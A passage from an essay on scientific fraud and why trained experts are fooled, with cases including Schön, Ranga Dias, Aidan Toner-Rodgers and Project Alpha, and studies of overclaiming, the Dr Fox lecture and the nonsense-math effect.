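The committee could not directly confirm or refute the physical claims because Schön had deleted virtually all the raw files, reportedly for lack of computer memory, and no working devices remained. In his reply, which appears in Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*, he admitted mistakes but said he had never wanted to mislead anybody and had observed the effects he reported. Paul McEuen of Cornell, who had found some of the substituted curves, told Physics Today he had known nothing about fabricated data. Duplicated noise had exposed Schön, but the inquiry needed access to the files to discover how much else was wrong.

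Bell Labs fired Schön in September 2002. Five weeks later the authors retracted eight papers in *Science*. They noted that the papers might contain some legitimate ideas (Semiconductor Digest, 2002).

### Ranga Dias's superconductors

Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, reported a room-temperature superconductor in *Nature* in 2020. The material, a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen, needed a pressure of about 2.7 million atmospheres. In March 2023 he reported a second one, made of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen, that needed only about 10,000 atmospheres. *Nature* retracted the first paper in 2022 and the second in November 2023. *Physical Review Letters* and *Chemical Communications* also retracted papers of his.

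Physicists test for superconductivity by checking whether a material's resistance falls to zero and whether it pushes out magnetic fields. The magnetic test is difficult at very high pressure because the sample has to fit between the tips of two diamonds, and most of the signal comes from the apparatus around it. Researchers therefore estimate this background and subtract it. As with Steorn's rotor, the result is a small difference between two large quantities, so a slight error in the background estimate can create a false sign of superconductivity or hide a real one.

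Referees who see only the subtracted curve have to trust that the subtraction was done correctly. The 2020 paper did not explain its data processing, according to Kowatek's *Superconductivity researcher found to have committed misconduct* (2024). Physicists outside the group questioned the data, and *Nature* withdrew the paper after a long exchange with the authors.

In May 2023, weeks after the second paper appeared, a Chinese team reported in *Nature* that it had made the compound and found no superconductivity near room temperature. In September, eight of Dias's co-authors asked the journal to retract the paper, according to Jewish World Review. The journal had already asked outside experts to re-examine it, and one of them reported that Dias had not answered their questions clearly or promptly.

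Rochester's first three inquiries found nothing. In the fourth, investigators interviewed Dias's students, who could not match the published data to what they had measured, according to the University of Göttingen's *Ranga Dias scandal* (2024). This was a much more direct check than any referee had made, because the students, unlike Schön's co-authors, had been present at the experiments. They also depended on Dias for their careers, though according to Inside Higher Ed they had repeatedly raised concerns.

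The University of Rochester began its fourth inquiry after the National Science Foundation, which had funded Dias, received complaints and directed the university to investigate in March 2023, according to the Monroe County Supreme Court's *Notice of Entry* (2024). A panel of three physicists spent ten months on 16 allegations. It concluded in February 2024 that Dias had committed fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and that he had "repeatedly lied" about data while *Nature* was reviewing his work, according to The Hindu.

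Dias denied misconduct and stood by the paper's conclusions. The Rochester Beacon's *Journal retracts second article led by UR physicist* (2023) printed a statement on his behalf saying he would resubmit the paper to a journal with a more independent editorial process. He also sued, alleging that the panel was biased and improperly formed. The judge dismissed the case as premature in April 2024 without ruling on his allegations. That November the university said he no longer worked there but did not say whether it had fired him. McGoron has since put the court papers, including Dias's replies to the panel, online in *Ranga Dias Lawsuit Files* (2025).

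Russell Hemley, a leading high-pressure physicist, also defended Dias, saying that his own laboratory had measured the lutetium compound and found the same signs of superconductivity. But Science News reported that the sample came from a collaboration with Dias's group, and other researchers doubted that the results showed superconductivity. A second laboratory can catch measurement errors by testing the original group's sample, but it needs to make its own sample to show that the published recipe works.

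### Aidan Toner-Rodgers and the anonymous company

In November 2024 Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. It described an experiment in which a large American company gave 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for designing materials. The tool supposedly raised the number of new materials by 44 percent, patent filings by 39 percent and product prototypes by 17 percent. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their output, while the weakest third gained little.

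Two MIT economists who had advised Toner-Rodgers praised his paper. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize in economics, called it "fantastic", and David Autor, a leading labour economist, said he was floored. The paper was well received at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress. Toner-Rodgers submitted it to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field. According to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a materials scientist, he wrote on his website that the journal had invited him to revise and resubmit it. If so, its referees had not seen a reason to reject it.

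Readers could examine his statistics, but they had to trust him about the company, which he did not name. Economists often promise a firm anonymity in exchange for data, so the omission was not suspicious in itself. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, asked whether such a company could exist. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. The tool also seemed too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. Dugan and Lahart's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* reports that Elkan wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025, and that they began to investigate.

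Later that month, Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com. The organization found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Nobody has established what he used it for, but its owner could send e-mails that seemed to come from Corning. Anyone verifying the data would have needed to find their own contact at the company.

MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor said the same and asked people not to rely on the findings. MIT did not publish the outcome of its review, citing student privacy law, so there is no public finding that Toner-Rodgers invented the data. He told fellow students that the data were real and that he had forged an agreement to use them after the company wanted to withdraw. Corning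 and 3M told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or given him data. The preprint server removed the paper.

The number of teams also changed between drafts, from 421 in a version from April 2024 to 221 in one from September. With 1,018 scientists, that raises the average team size from 2.4 people to 4.6. A researcher can redefine a team for good reasons, but an adviser who compared the drafts would have had cause to ask for the staff list. Autor would not say whether he had seen the April draft.

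Materials scientists could see problems that economists were likely to miss. The BS Detector pointed out that the paper used a single score for how closely new materials resembled old ones, although alloys and polymers are hard to compare on one scale. Every outcome was also unusually clear for a large trial in a real company. The post appeared on the day of MIT's statement, so its author was writing with hindsight. But he also noted that Robert Palgrave, a materials scientist, had expressed doubts when the paper first came out, particularly about how it defined novelty.

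### Why expected results draw less scrutiny

The BS Detector's author saw the news coverage in 2024 but didn't open the paper, because the finding that AI made researchers more productive seemed unsurprising. This was a reasonable way to save time, since readers can't check everything and a result that fits what they already know is less likely to be wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that one paper in a thousand is a forgery. Honest experiments give the expected result half the time and a startling one only once in a thousand. Forgers choose the expected result nine times out of ten and a startling one otherwise. About one in 11 startling papers is then a forgery, compared with about one in 550 papers with the expected result. A reader with limited time should check the startling papers, but nine-tenths of the forgeries report the expected result.

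Schön told the committee that he had really observed an effect and had altered data to make it more convincing. Whether or not that was true, data altered to look more convincing will also give referees fewer reasons to object.

Dias's first claim was spectacular but fitted a trend. Other groups had already reported superconductivity in hydrogen compounds at about −70°C and then about −20°C, so 15°C looked like the next step. *Nature* took almost two years to retract that paper, but only eight months to retract the second, which followed no such trend. The cases also differed because Dias already had a retraction by 2023, and because far more laboratories can reach the 10,000 atmospheres his second claim required than the 2.7 million required by the first. LK-99, a supposed superconductor announced that July, needed no added pressure, and laboratories began testing it within days.

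Toner-Rodgers's paper fits this explanation less well. Autor had argued that AI could narrow the gap between workers, and Acemoglu doubted that it would raise productivity much. Both praised the paper even though its findings went against their views. A moderately surprising result can be more attractive than an expected one, because it seems to add to what the reader knows without contradicting anything well established.

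### What peer review checks

Referees ask whether the methods could support the conclusions, whether the analysis is correct and whether the work is new. In doing so, they assume that the authors did what they describe. When that is true, referees can find a missing control, a bad calibration or a statistical mistake, because an honest description of the work reveals the flaw.

A forger can remove a paper's weaknesses before submitting it. If a referee asks for another control experiment, an honest group may spend months on it and get a result that undermines their claim, whereas a forger can invent a supporting result in an afternoon. The referee's criticism can therefore make a fraudulent paper more convincing.

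Reviewers also fail to check facts that anyone could verify. The company GPTZero examined 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025 and found at least 100 invented references across 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. GPTZero sells a tool for checking references, so it had an interest in finding false ones, and a false reference doesn't prove that the research is false. But looking up a reference takes a minute, while tracing a data set to its source may take days.

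Auditing every paper would be expensive. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions that year, and at one day per paper, one auditor would need almost a century of working days to check the raw data. Selective audits would be cheaper, and so would requiring authors to keep their raw files. Schön would have broken such a rule by deleting his files, whatever they contained.

Since the Toner-Rodgers case, MIT's economics professors have discussed examining the raw data behind graduate students' papers. This would make forgery harder, because thousands of records would have to agree with one another and with the published averages. But a forger could still invent the records, so the examiner would also need to ask the company, through a contact the student did not supply, whether the records came from there.

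## Does technical training protect people, and where does it fail?

Case histories can't show whether training usually helps, so several researchers have compared people with different amounts and kinds of training. Most asked about the paranormal or astrology, which people in every field have heard of. Their results suggest that general education gives little protection. Training seems to help more when it covers the methods behind the particular claim.

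### Surveys of belief by education and field

In 1973 Mahlon Wagner and Mary Monnet surveyed American professors about extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to learn things without using the senses. They sent out 2,400 questionnaires and received 1,188 replies. Two-thirds of those who replied called ESP an established fact or a likely possibility (Zetetic Scholar, 1979).

| Field | Replies | Favourable to ESP | Called ESP impossible |
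|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | 294 | 55% | 3% |
| Psychology | 73 | 34% | 34% |
| Other social sciences | 166 | 66% | 0% |
| Humanities | 212 | 73% | 4% |
| Education | 244 | 74% | 1% |
| Arts | 175 | 79% | 2% |

Natural scientists were more sceptical of ESP than professors of arts or education, but more than half were still favourable to it. Psychologists were much more sceptical than any other group. Their training is the most relevant, because a typical ESP experiment is a psychology experiment, with human subjects, guesses and statistics. Wagner and Monnet speculated that psychologists doubted ESP because they knew how such experiments go wrong. Natural scientists had read fewer books by ESP researchers and relied more on hearsay and on their sense of what was possible.

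Psychologists may also have been prejudiced. In an experiment published in 1970, Goodstein and Brazis asked 1,000 psychologists to assess a study of astrology, and only 282 replied. Those who read that the study had found no effect rated it as better designed than did those who read that it had found one. A study's result doesn't change the quality of its design, although a surprising result is a good reason to look harder for flaws.

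Training in psychology didn't produce agreement either. In a 1952 survey of 349 psychologists, 17 percent were favourable to ESP and 10 percent called it impossible. In a small 1973 survey, both figures were 34 percent, and far fewer psychologists were undecided.

It is less clear how professors compare with the public. In a 1978 Gallup poll of 1,553 American adults, 51 percent believed in ESP, as did about two-thirds of those with a college background. This would make professors more credulous than the average American, except that a professor who calls ESP a likely possibility doesn't necessarily believe in it, and half of the professors did not reply. In Canada in 1979, Laura Otis found professors more sceptical than either students or the public. James McClenon's survey of leading members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, published in 1982, found only 29 percent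 favourable to ESP.

Interest in a subject can also counteract the skepticism that training encourages. *'Mystic' beliefs prevalent* (Times Higher Education, 1998) reported that 67 percent of surveyed academics who study consciousness said ESP was possible. People who already take such claims seriously are more likely to choose that field.

Surveys of students show a similar pattern. Sugarman, Impey and colleagues (2011) surveyed nearly 10,000 undergraduates at a large American university over twenty years and found that 78 percent considered astrology at least "sort of" scientific. Science students did better, but only 52 percent said it was not at all scientific. Knowing more scientific facts was only weakly related to rejecting astrology, probably because a student can learn what a molecule is without learning how to test a horoscope.

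Some psychologists think a person's style of reasoning matters more than the facts they know. A common test question is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. In two samples totalling nearly 500 people, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2012) found that those who did well on such questions were less likely to believe in the paranormal.

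This correlation doesn't show that teaching people to reason carefully would change their beliefs. A well-known experiment seemed to show that it could weaken religious belief. In one part, 57 students looked at pictures of statues, and those who saw Rodin's *The Thinker* reported weaker belief in God than those who saw a discus thrower. Sanchez and colleagues (2017) repeated that part with 941 people and found no effect.

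Analytic ability may also do little to protect people who aren't motivated to use it. Ståhl and van Prooijen (2018) found that better analytic thinkers were more sceptical of the paranormal only if they also thought it important to base beliefs on evidence.

Studies of fraud victims come closer to an investor's problem, because the victims lost money. In the *Investor Fraud Study* (2006), the Consumer Fraud Research Group found that victims of investment fraud answered more questions about finance correctly than non-victims. People who know about investments tend to have money to invest and to hear more sales pitches, which gives them more opportunities to be defrauded, so the finding does not show that knowledge made the victims easier to deceive.

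Engels, Kumar and Philip (2020) found that financial knowledge slightly improved people's ability to detect fraud. A one-standard-deviation increase in knowledge, roughly the step from average to the top sixth, raised the probability of detection by three percentage points.

### Are engineers more likely to believe?

Wagner and Monnet had no category for engineers, the group that people most often accuse of believing strange things. The accusation is called the Salem hypothesis, after Bruce Salem, who argued about evolution online in the 1990s. Accounts of what he noticed differ. According to Freethought Blogs' *The Salem Hypothesis* (2006), creationists who claimed scientific authority almost always had engineering degrees. Sandwalk's *Gil Dodgen Explains the Salem Conjecture* (2011) says only that a substantial percentage of such creationists were engineers, and that Salem did not think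 most engineers were creationists.

Even if the stronger version is true, it doesn't show that engineering makes people credulous. Steven Dutch, a geologist at the University of Wisconsin–Green Bay, lists many engineers and industrial scientists who have supported pseudoscience (*Those Who Can, Teach. Those Who Can't, Do*). But he explains that such a list can mislead because most technically trained people work in industry, so most technically trained believers will too.

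Suppose that 800,000 people with technical training work in applied jobs and 200,000 in universities. If 1 percent of each group believes a false claim, 8,000 of the believers work in applied jobs and 2,000 in universities. Four out of five believers therefore work in applied jobs, even though both groups are equally likely to believe the claim. Even if the academics were twice as likely to believe it, two-thirds of the believers would still work in applied jobs.

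A fair test therefore has to compare engineers' share of believers with their share of the population the believers came from. *Engineers and woo*, a page from a wiki that criticises pseudoscience, suggests that engineers would make up 15 to 20 percent of believers with higher degrees if they were no more credulous than anyone else. The page gives little support for this range, but using it is better than making no comparison.

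In March 2007, four of the 14 members of a leading creationist institute's technical advisory board were engineers, according to Dutch. If engineers made up 17.5 percent of the candidates, a board chosen at random would include at least four about one time in five. The board is far too small to show whether engineers are overrepresented among creationists, and the institute didn't choose its members at random.

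A public list of scientists who doubt Darwin's theory provides a larger sample. A Skepticblog post (2009) reported many engineers among the list's 700 names but acknowledged that nobody at the blog had counted them and that the impression might be confirmation bias, the habit of noticing whatever fits a belief. Kenneth Chang of *The New York Times* had published a count of a shorter version in 2006, in which 75 of the 514 signatories were engineers. That is about 15 percent, roughly the share expected if engineers were no more likely to sign than other people with doctorates.

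Other writers treat the hypothesis as established without such a count. Paleocave's *Why do Engineers prefer to think unscientifically*, a blog post by an aerospace engineer, says the effect has been quantified but offers three anecdotes. Sandwalk (2007) more carefully presents the idea as a conjecture because the data are only anecdotal, and treats religious belief as the most important factor.

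If engineers are in fact over-represented among educated creationists, the reason might simply be that biologists are under-represented. Biology students spend years studying the evidence for evolution, while engineering students can graduate without encountering it. Mind Matters' *The Salem Hypothesis* (2022), which defends the idea that the universe was designed, favors the explanation that engineers can see the limits of what chance produces. Dutch himself thinks professionals are probably less likely than the public to accept pseudoscience.

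### Overestimating one's own knowledge

The surveys don't show how a trained person comes to accept a false claim. People who consider themselves knowledgeable may not notice when they reach the limit of what they know.

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked people how well they knew various financial terms, some of which the researchers had invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiar they said they were with the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. People who thought they knew biology did the same with invented biological terms. The pattern remained even when people were warned that some of the terms were invented.

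The researchers tested whether these results meant only that boastful people boast about everything. They gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel more knowledgeable, and then asked about places that don't exist. People who had taken the easy quiz claimed to know more of these places, which suggests that feeling expert itself leads people to claim knowledge they don't have.

The same three psychologists reported in 2024 that people who actually knew more about a subject were less likely to claim false knowledge of it. An electrochemist is therefore probably less likely than a layperson to claim to recognize an invented term in electrochemistry. The risk is greater for people who are more confident than their knowledge justifies.

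People can also forget what they learned while remaining confident that they know it. For *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they could explain various topics, write out full explanations, and then rate their understanding again. A large drop between the two ratings meant that they had overestimated themselves. People with more education judged themselves accurately on everyday topics but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own college major. A further experiment suggested that they hadn't noticed how much they had forgotten.

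The participants had degrees but were not specialists who use the material every week and so have less chance to forget it. The result applies more directly to an investor who studied physics twenty years ago than to those specialists. The investor may remember once understanding thermodynamics and feel no need to look anything up, but writing out the explanation would show them what they have forgotten.

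### Judging outside one's field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne coined the term "epistemic trespassing" for when experts rely on their expertise in one field to pass judgement in another, where they lack it. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), he points out that many questions need knowledge from several fields. The E-Cat tests, for example, needed knowledge of ceramics as well as nuclear physics.

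Ballantyne accepts that people can sometimes cross into another field, since some skills transfer. But someone without expertise in that field is often badly placed to tell whether their own skills are enough. His paper makes a philosophical argument and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often people who cross fields go wrong.

Eric Laithwaite, a British professor of electrical engineering and a pioneer of the linear motor, is a well-known example. In the 1970s he began arguing that spinning gyroscopes broke the accepted laws of mechanics. He gave impressive demonstrations in which he lifted a heavy spinning wheel on the end of a shaft with one hand.

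Suppose that the wheel has a mass of 10 kilograms and the hand is 80 centimetres away from it. If the wheel isn't spinning, the lifter has to supply two things:

- an upward force of 10 × 9.8 = 98 newtons, to support the weight
- a twist of 98 × 0.8 ≈ 78 newton-metres, to keep the shaft level

Few people could supply the twist with one wrist. If the wheel spins fast enough and can swing around the lifter, gravity turns its axis sideways instead of tipping it down. The lifter no longer has to supply the twist, so the wheel feels much lighter. The lifter still pushes up with 98 newtons on average, and could check this by standing on a scale.

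Bradshaw (1999), in the online post *Brain Eater Syndrome*, attributes Laithwaite's mistake to the way electrical engineers learn physics. They have to use results from many areas of the subject, so they often learn simplified explanations. A clever engineer may correctly notice that one of these is wrong, and then assume that physicists have nothing better. Bradshaw recalls a lecture in about 1988 in which Laithwaite reached a standard piece of vector mathematics and said he was using his own version because the usual one gave the wrong results. The physics students in the audience had generally followed him until then.

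This is one listener's memory, and nobody seems to have tested his explanation, but it fits Dutch's example of a semiconductor specialist who concluded that climate models must be unreliable because it is hard to predict how thin films form on chips. The specialist was right about the chips, but knowing how films form is very little help in understanding how the atmosphere absorbs heat.

Staying within one's specialty doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The engineer who writes for Paleocave knew a gifted structural analyst who watched a television programme and came to believe that the impact of the aircraft could not have brought down the World Trade Center. Dutch says that petroleum geologists resisted continental drift because their experience of finding oil was little help in judging the new evidence.

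### Using skill to defend a side

People can also use good technical skills to reach the conclusion they prefer. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this with 1,111 American adults in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Some saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream and had to say whether it helped:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
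|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The last column gives the calculation, which participants had to do themselves. Patients did better without the cream, but many people conclude that it works because 223 is the largest number. People who were good with numbers answered correctly more often.

Other participants saw the same numbers as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. The researchers swapped the column headings for some of them, so that the correct answer pleased liberals in one version and conservatives in the other. Highly numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, compared with about 25 points for less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people checked the figures carefully when the obvious answer displeased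 them and stopped early when it pleased them.

The finding that numeracy makes people more partisan has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a large representative sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Numeracy does clearly help people with the skin cream problem. Nobody in either study was judging an invention they had worked on or paid for, where the motive to reach a particular answer might be stronger.

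A technically trained person may not notice such a bias, and so may not correct for it. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several common errors of judgement to students and asked how prone they themselves and other people were to each. Most of the 482 participants in the first study thought that other people were more prone, and those who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability were, if anything, slightly more likely to think so.

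An able person might be right to claim less bias than average, but when the researchers tested the students on the errors themselves, those who admitted to being as biased as everyone else were no better at avoiding them. Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) likewise found that this blind spot was largely separate from intelligence. People with a larger blind spot also gave less weight to other people's advice, so a brilliant investigator will not necessarily accept help.

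### Project Alpha

All of these errors can occur when everyone is honest. Scientists face a further problem when they study someone who wants to deceive them. James Randi, a magician who investigated claims of psychic powers, arranged a hoax to show how badly scientists could handle such deception.

In 1979 James McDonnell, the founder of an aircraft company, gave $500,000 to Washington University in St. Louis for a laboratory to study psychic powers. Peter Phillips, a physicist, directed it. The laboratory appealed for volunteers who could bend metal with their minds. Two of those who replied, apparently independently, were Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, teenage magicians working with Randi.

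Randi told them to admit the hoax at once if anyone asked directly whether they were faking. He also sent the researchers 22 letters warning them about tricks and offering to help. These details come from a *Washington Post* report by Philip Hilts, reproduced in a 1983 US government memo, *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research*.

The tricks were simple:

- In one test, the experimenters sealed a picture in an envelope with staples and left Edwards alone with it. He pulled out the staples, looked at the picture and put them back. Once he lost a staple in the dark, so he asked to feel the envelope again, named the picture and tore the envelope open himself.
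- Phillips and three others each held several keys in a closed fist, and one key came out bent. Edwards had picked up the keys and bent one earlier, when nobody was paying attention.
- The experimenters laid a metal rod in a plastic mould that was meant to prevent anyone from bending it. The magicians bent it before it went in, held it at an angle that made it look straight and slowly turned it.
- Strange marks appeared on photographic film because the magicians had taken pictures while the experimenters were looking elsewhere.

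The pair also climbed into the laboratory through a window at night and left effects for the staff to find in the morning. Krippner (2016), reviewing *The Project Alpha Papers*, reports that Phillips considered this explanation but did not mention it to his staff because he saw no real motive for it. Krippner, who was president of the Parapsychological Association during the later part of the hoax, found Phillips's silence puzzling. Phillips told Hilts that at one point he was 80 percent sure the powers were real.

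In August 1981 Phillips showed a video of the pair to a meeting of parapsychologists and asked for advice. Many were sceptical, and Randi brought a tape that showed how to fake similar effects. The laboratory then took Randi's advice and tightened its controls, and the pair's apparent powers vanished. The laboratory stopped working with them in 1982, and Randi revealed the hoax in January 1983.

The two sides still disagreed about what the hoax had proved. The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha* exaggerates when it says that the magicians fooled the scientists for four years, since the laboratory tightened its controls in 1981 and dropped the magicians in 1982. Phillips (2015), in *The Project Alpha Papers*, an archive of articles from both sides, stresses that the laboratory never claimed to have proved anything and that its final experiments were free of fraud. He also says that he and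 his colleague added words such as "apparently" to their early report after talking to Randi and hearing a rumour that the two subjects were tricksters.

Both accounts fit the conclusion that the scientists could run a sound test once they took deception seriously. By then, they had spent about two years watching tricks. Phillips had deliberately started with loose controls to avoid missing a weak but real effect. A physicist might sensibly do that with a new material, but here it gave the magicians time to learn how the laboratory worked.

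### Why conjurors notice what physicists miss

Randi wrote in *Skeptic* that a motivated person will go out of their way to deceive an observer, unlike a bacterium or a crystal. Martin Gardner, the mathematics writer, made the same point in *Smith and Blackburn* (Gardner, 1991) and thought that scientific training could even make people easier to fool. Project Alpha illustrates why some good scientific habits fail against a cheat, but it can't show that training makes people easier to fool, because nobody tried the same tricks on people without training.

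A physicist who doubts a measurement usually repeats it or buys a better instrument. Averaging 100 readings makes a random error ten times smaller, but neither approach helps if someone has interfered with the object. Randi has said that the magicians sometimes swapped the labels on spoons. If two spoons differ in height by 2 millimetres and someone swaps their labels between measurements, a spoon will seem to have bent by 2 millimetres, even if the gauge is accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre.

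Statistics has a similar limit. Very long odds against chance rule out luck, but a subject who can see the answers can produce the same odds. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, the psychologist Charles Tart defended an ESP experiment whose results had odds of a million billion billion to one against chance. He thought it wrong to criticise such results without proof that a subject had cheated. Gardner accepted that a fault in Tart's machine could not explain the odds, but objected that the design left room for cheating.

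A conjuror starts by asking how he would produce the effect himself, so he pays attention to what happens before the test officially begins, who chose the objects and who handled them last. In a telepathy test in London in the 1880s, the investigators blindfolded G. A. Smith, filled his ears with putty, covered him with blankets and put thick rugs under his feet. His partner, Douglas Blackburn, was shown a complicated drawing and was supposed to send it to him by thought. The investigators had blocked every signal they could think of, but when Smith asked for a pencil, they let Blackburn hand him one, which gave Blackburn a way to pass him a copy of the drawing.

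Years later, Blackburn said he had copied the drawing onto cigarette paper and hidden it in the pencil, and that Smith had read it under the blankets by the light of a luminous slate. Smith denied any trickery. Gardner says he knows of no parapsychologist today who doubts Blackburn's account, and that anyone who knew a little conjuring would not have let the pencil reach Smith.

A performer can also deceive scientists by choosing the form of the challenge. In the 1880s Lulu Hurst appeared to overpower strong men on stage and, according to Randi, fooled the physicists Oliver Lodge and William Crookes. In one trick, two men gripped one end of a broomstick with their hands close together and tried to push the other end down against her finger. If the stick is 1.2 metres long and the men push down 30 centimetres from their end while pulling up at the end itself, they must push with four newtons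 and pull with three to put one newton on her finger. Any physicist can do this calculation, but the audience was watching a contest of strength and saw no reason to do it.

Scientists can learn to look for signs of trickery without becoming magicians. When Krippner and the psychologist William Braud visited the St. Louis laboratory in 1982, Braud watched one of the pair through a one-way window and saw him handling what looked like an invisible thread. The visitors suspected that Randi had sent the pair, but they didn't ask directly, which would have brought a confession. A staff member replied that some people cheat and also have real powers. That may be true of a particular person, but by that reasoning, catching someone cheating can never count as evidence against their claim.

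The clearest evidence that a conjuror helps comes from a later case in Scotland. A young man who said he could bend metal objects inside a sealed cube took the cube home to do it. The researchers examined it afterwards and found no sign of tampering. Krippner quotes their report that Randi then inspected the cube and told them someone had taken it apart and reassembled it, and that they could see how once he had pointed this out. They sent him an identical cube to make secure, and he returned it with a second protected object of his own. The young man never managed to bend the metal in either.

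## Which features of presentation persuade experts?

Randi's magicians fooled a physicist by controlling what he could see. Someone promoting a technical claim can also control how it sounds. Psychologists have tested whether a confident manner, an equation or a scientific term makes people rate something more highly when it adds nothing to the content. The results depend heavily on what the audience already knows.

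### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1970 an actor who knew nothing about game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, posed as Dr Myron L. Fox and lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". His audience was eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and other educators at a training conference. According to Significance's *PhDs couldn’t tell an actor from a renowned scientist*, they believed he was a pupil of John von Neumann, one of the field's founders. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly, who published the experiment in 1973, based his script on a *Scientific American* article and filled it with invented words, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. He spoke for an hour and then took questions for half an hour.

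Everyone in that audience said Fox had stimulated their thinking, and about 90 percent said his material was well organised. The researchers then showed a film of the lecture to 11 mental health educators and to 33 educators and administrators, who also liked it. At least one listener claimed to have read Fox's publications, much as people in the overclaiming experiments claimed to recognise invented terms.

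The listeners at the Michael Fox lecture were trained people, some of them specialists in teaching, but there is no sign that any of them knew its subject, game theory. The questions they answered, listed in the forum thread *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, covered matters such as whether he seemed interested in his subject and used enough examples. None asked whether the lecture made sense. A listener who was completely lost could truthfully give him good marks for enthusiasm, and one wrote that the talk was "too intellectual". Ware himself soon conceded in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974) that nobody had measured learning or asked about it, so the original study couldn't show that the audience was under any illusion.

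In one study, an actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, and 207 students each watched one. The lectures made 26, 14 or 4 real points, in either a lively or a dull style. The lively lecture with 4 points got an average rating of 53.9 and the dull one with 26 points got 48.7, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The lively lectures got similar ratings however many points they made. But lively delivery also raised scores on a test of the material, so the students had reason to value it.

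*Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of forty years of this research, describes a reanalysis of the follow-up experiments. When students expected a reward for doing well on the test, only the content affected their ratings and scores.

*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (Peer and Babad, 2014) is the best check on the original lecture. Peer and Babad showed the original film to several groups of students and again got favourable ratings. According to *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014), the ratings stayed favourable even when the researchers left out the introduction that called Fox a world expert. The researchers then asked students whether they had learned anything, which the 1973 study had not done, and most said they had learned nothing. Strømsø points out that a substantial minority, about 30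 percent, thought they had learned something from the hour-long nonsensical lecture.

Peer and Babad also tested students who had studied game theory. These students found Fox engaging and entertaining but told the researchers that the content was meaningless. Anyone who looked only at the original questionnaire would have thought Fox had fooled them.

### Hard prose and meaningless equations

Specialists can respond to style even within their own field. In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, Armstrong (1980) rewrote the conclusions of four management papers in easier language, trying to keep the content the same. He also made harder versions of two. He asked 32 management professors, most of whom had refereed papers for journals, to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The easy versions averaged about 3.3 and the originals about 4.1.

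The professors in Armstrong's study seem to have marked down unusually plain writing without rewarding extra difficulty. Armstrong concluded more broadly that unclear writing impresses academics, but the two harder versions scored slightly below the originals, 3.6 against 3.9 and 4.1 against 4.3. The research was also real, so the professors weren't accepting nonsense. With only four passages, one odd result could change the conclusion.

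Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to rate the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among islanders and one on how a prison record affects job applications. For each person, one of the two abstracts had an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times, whose symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

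| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The equation impressed readers in the last two groups. It had no measurable effect on people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, and the 16 people with medical degrees were too few to draw a conclusion from. Reading a lot of research did not protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 reports.

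Both abstracts were social science, so the readers whose training was closest to the subject were among those impressed by the equation. Knowing the field that the added material comes from seems to protect a reader. An investor who understands the battery market but not electrochemistry may lack that protection. Even the scientifically trained group did not clearly rate the abstract lower, although the added sentence made no sense. Eriksson cautions that he didn't test whether mathematical training itself made the difference, and most of his participants had master's degrees and were not working researchers.

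### Irrelevant neuroscience and scientific references

Deena Weisberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2008. They paired psychological findings with explanations that were either good or circular, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. A circular explanation might say that people remember faces well because they are good at recognising them. It is still circular if it adds that a face-processing area of the brain becomes active.

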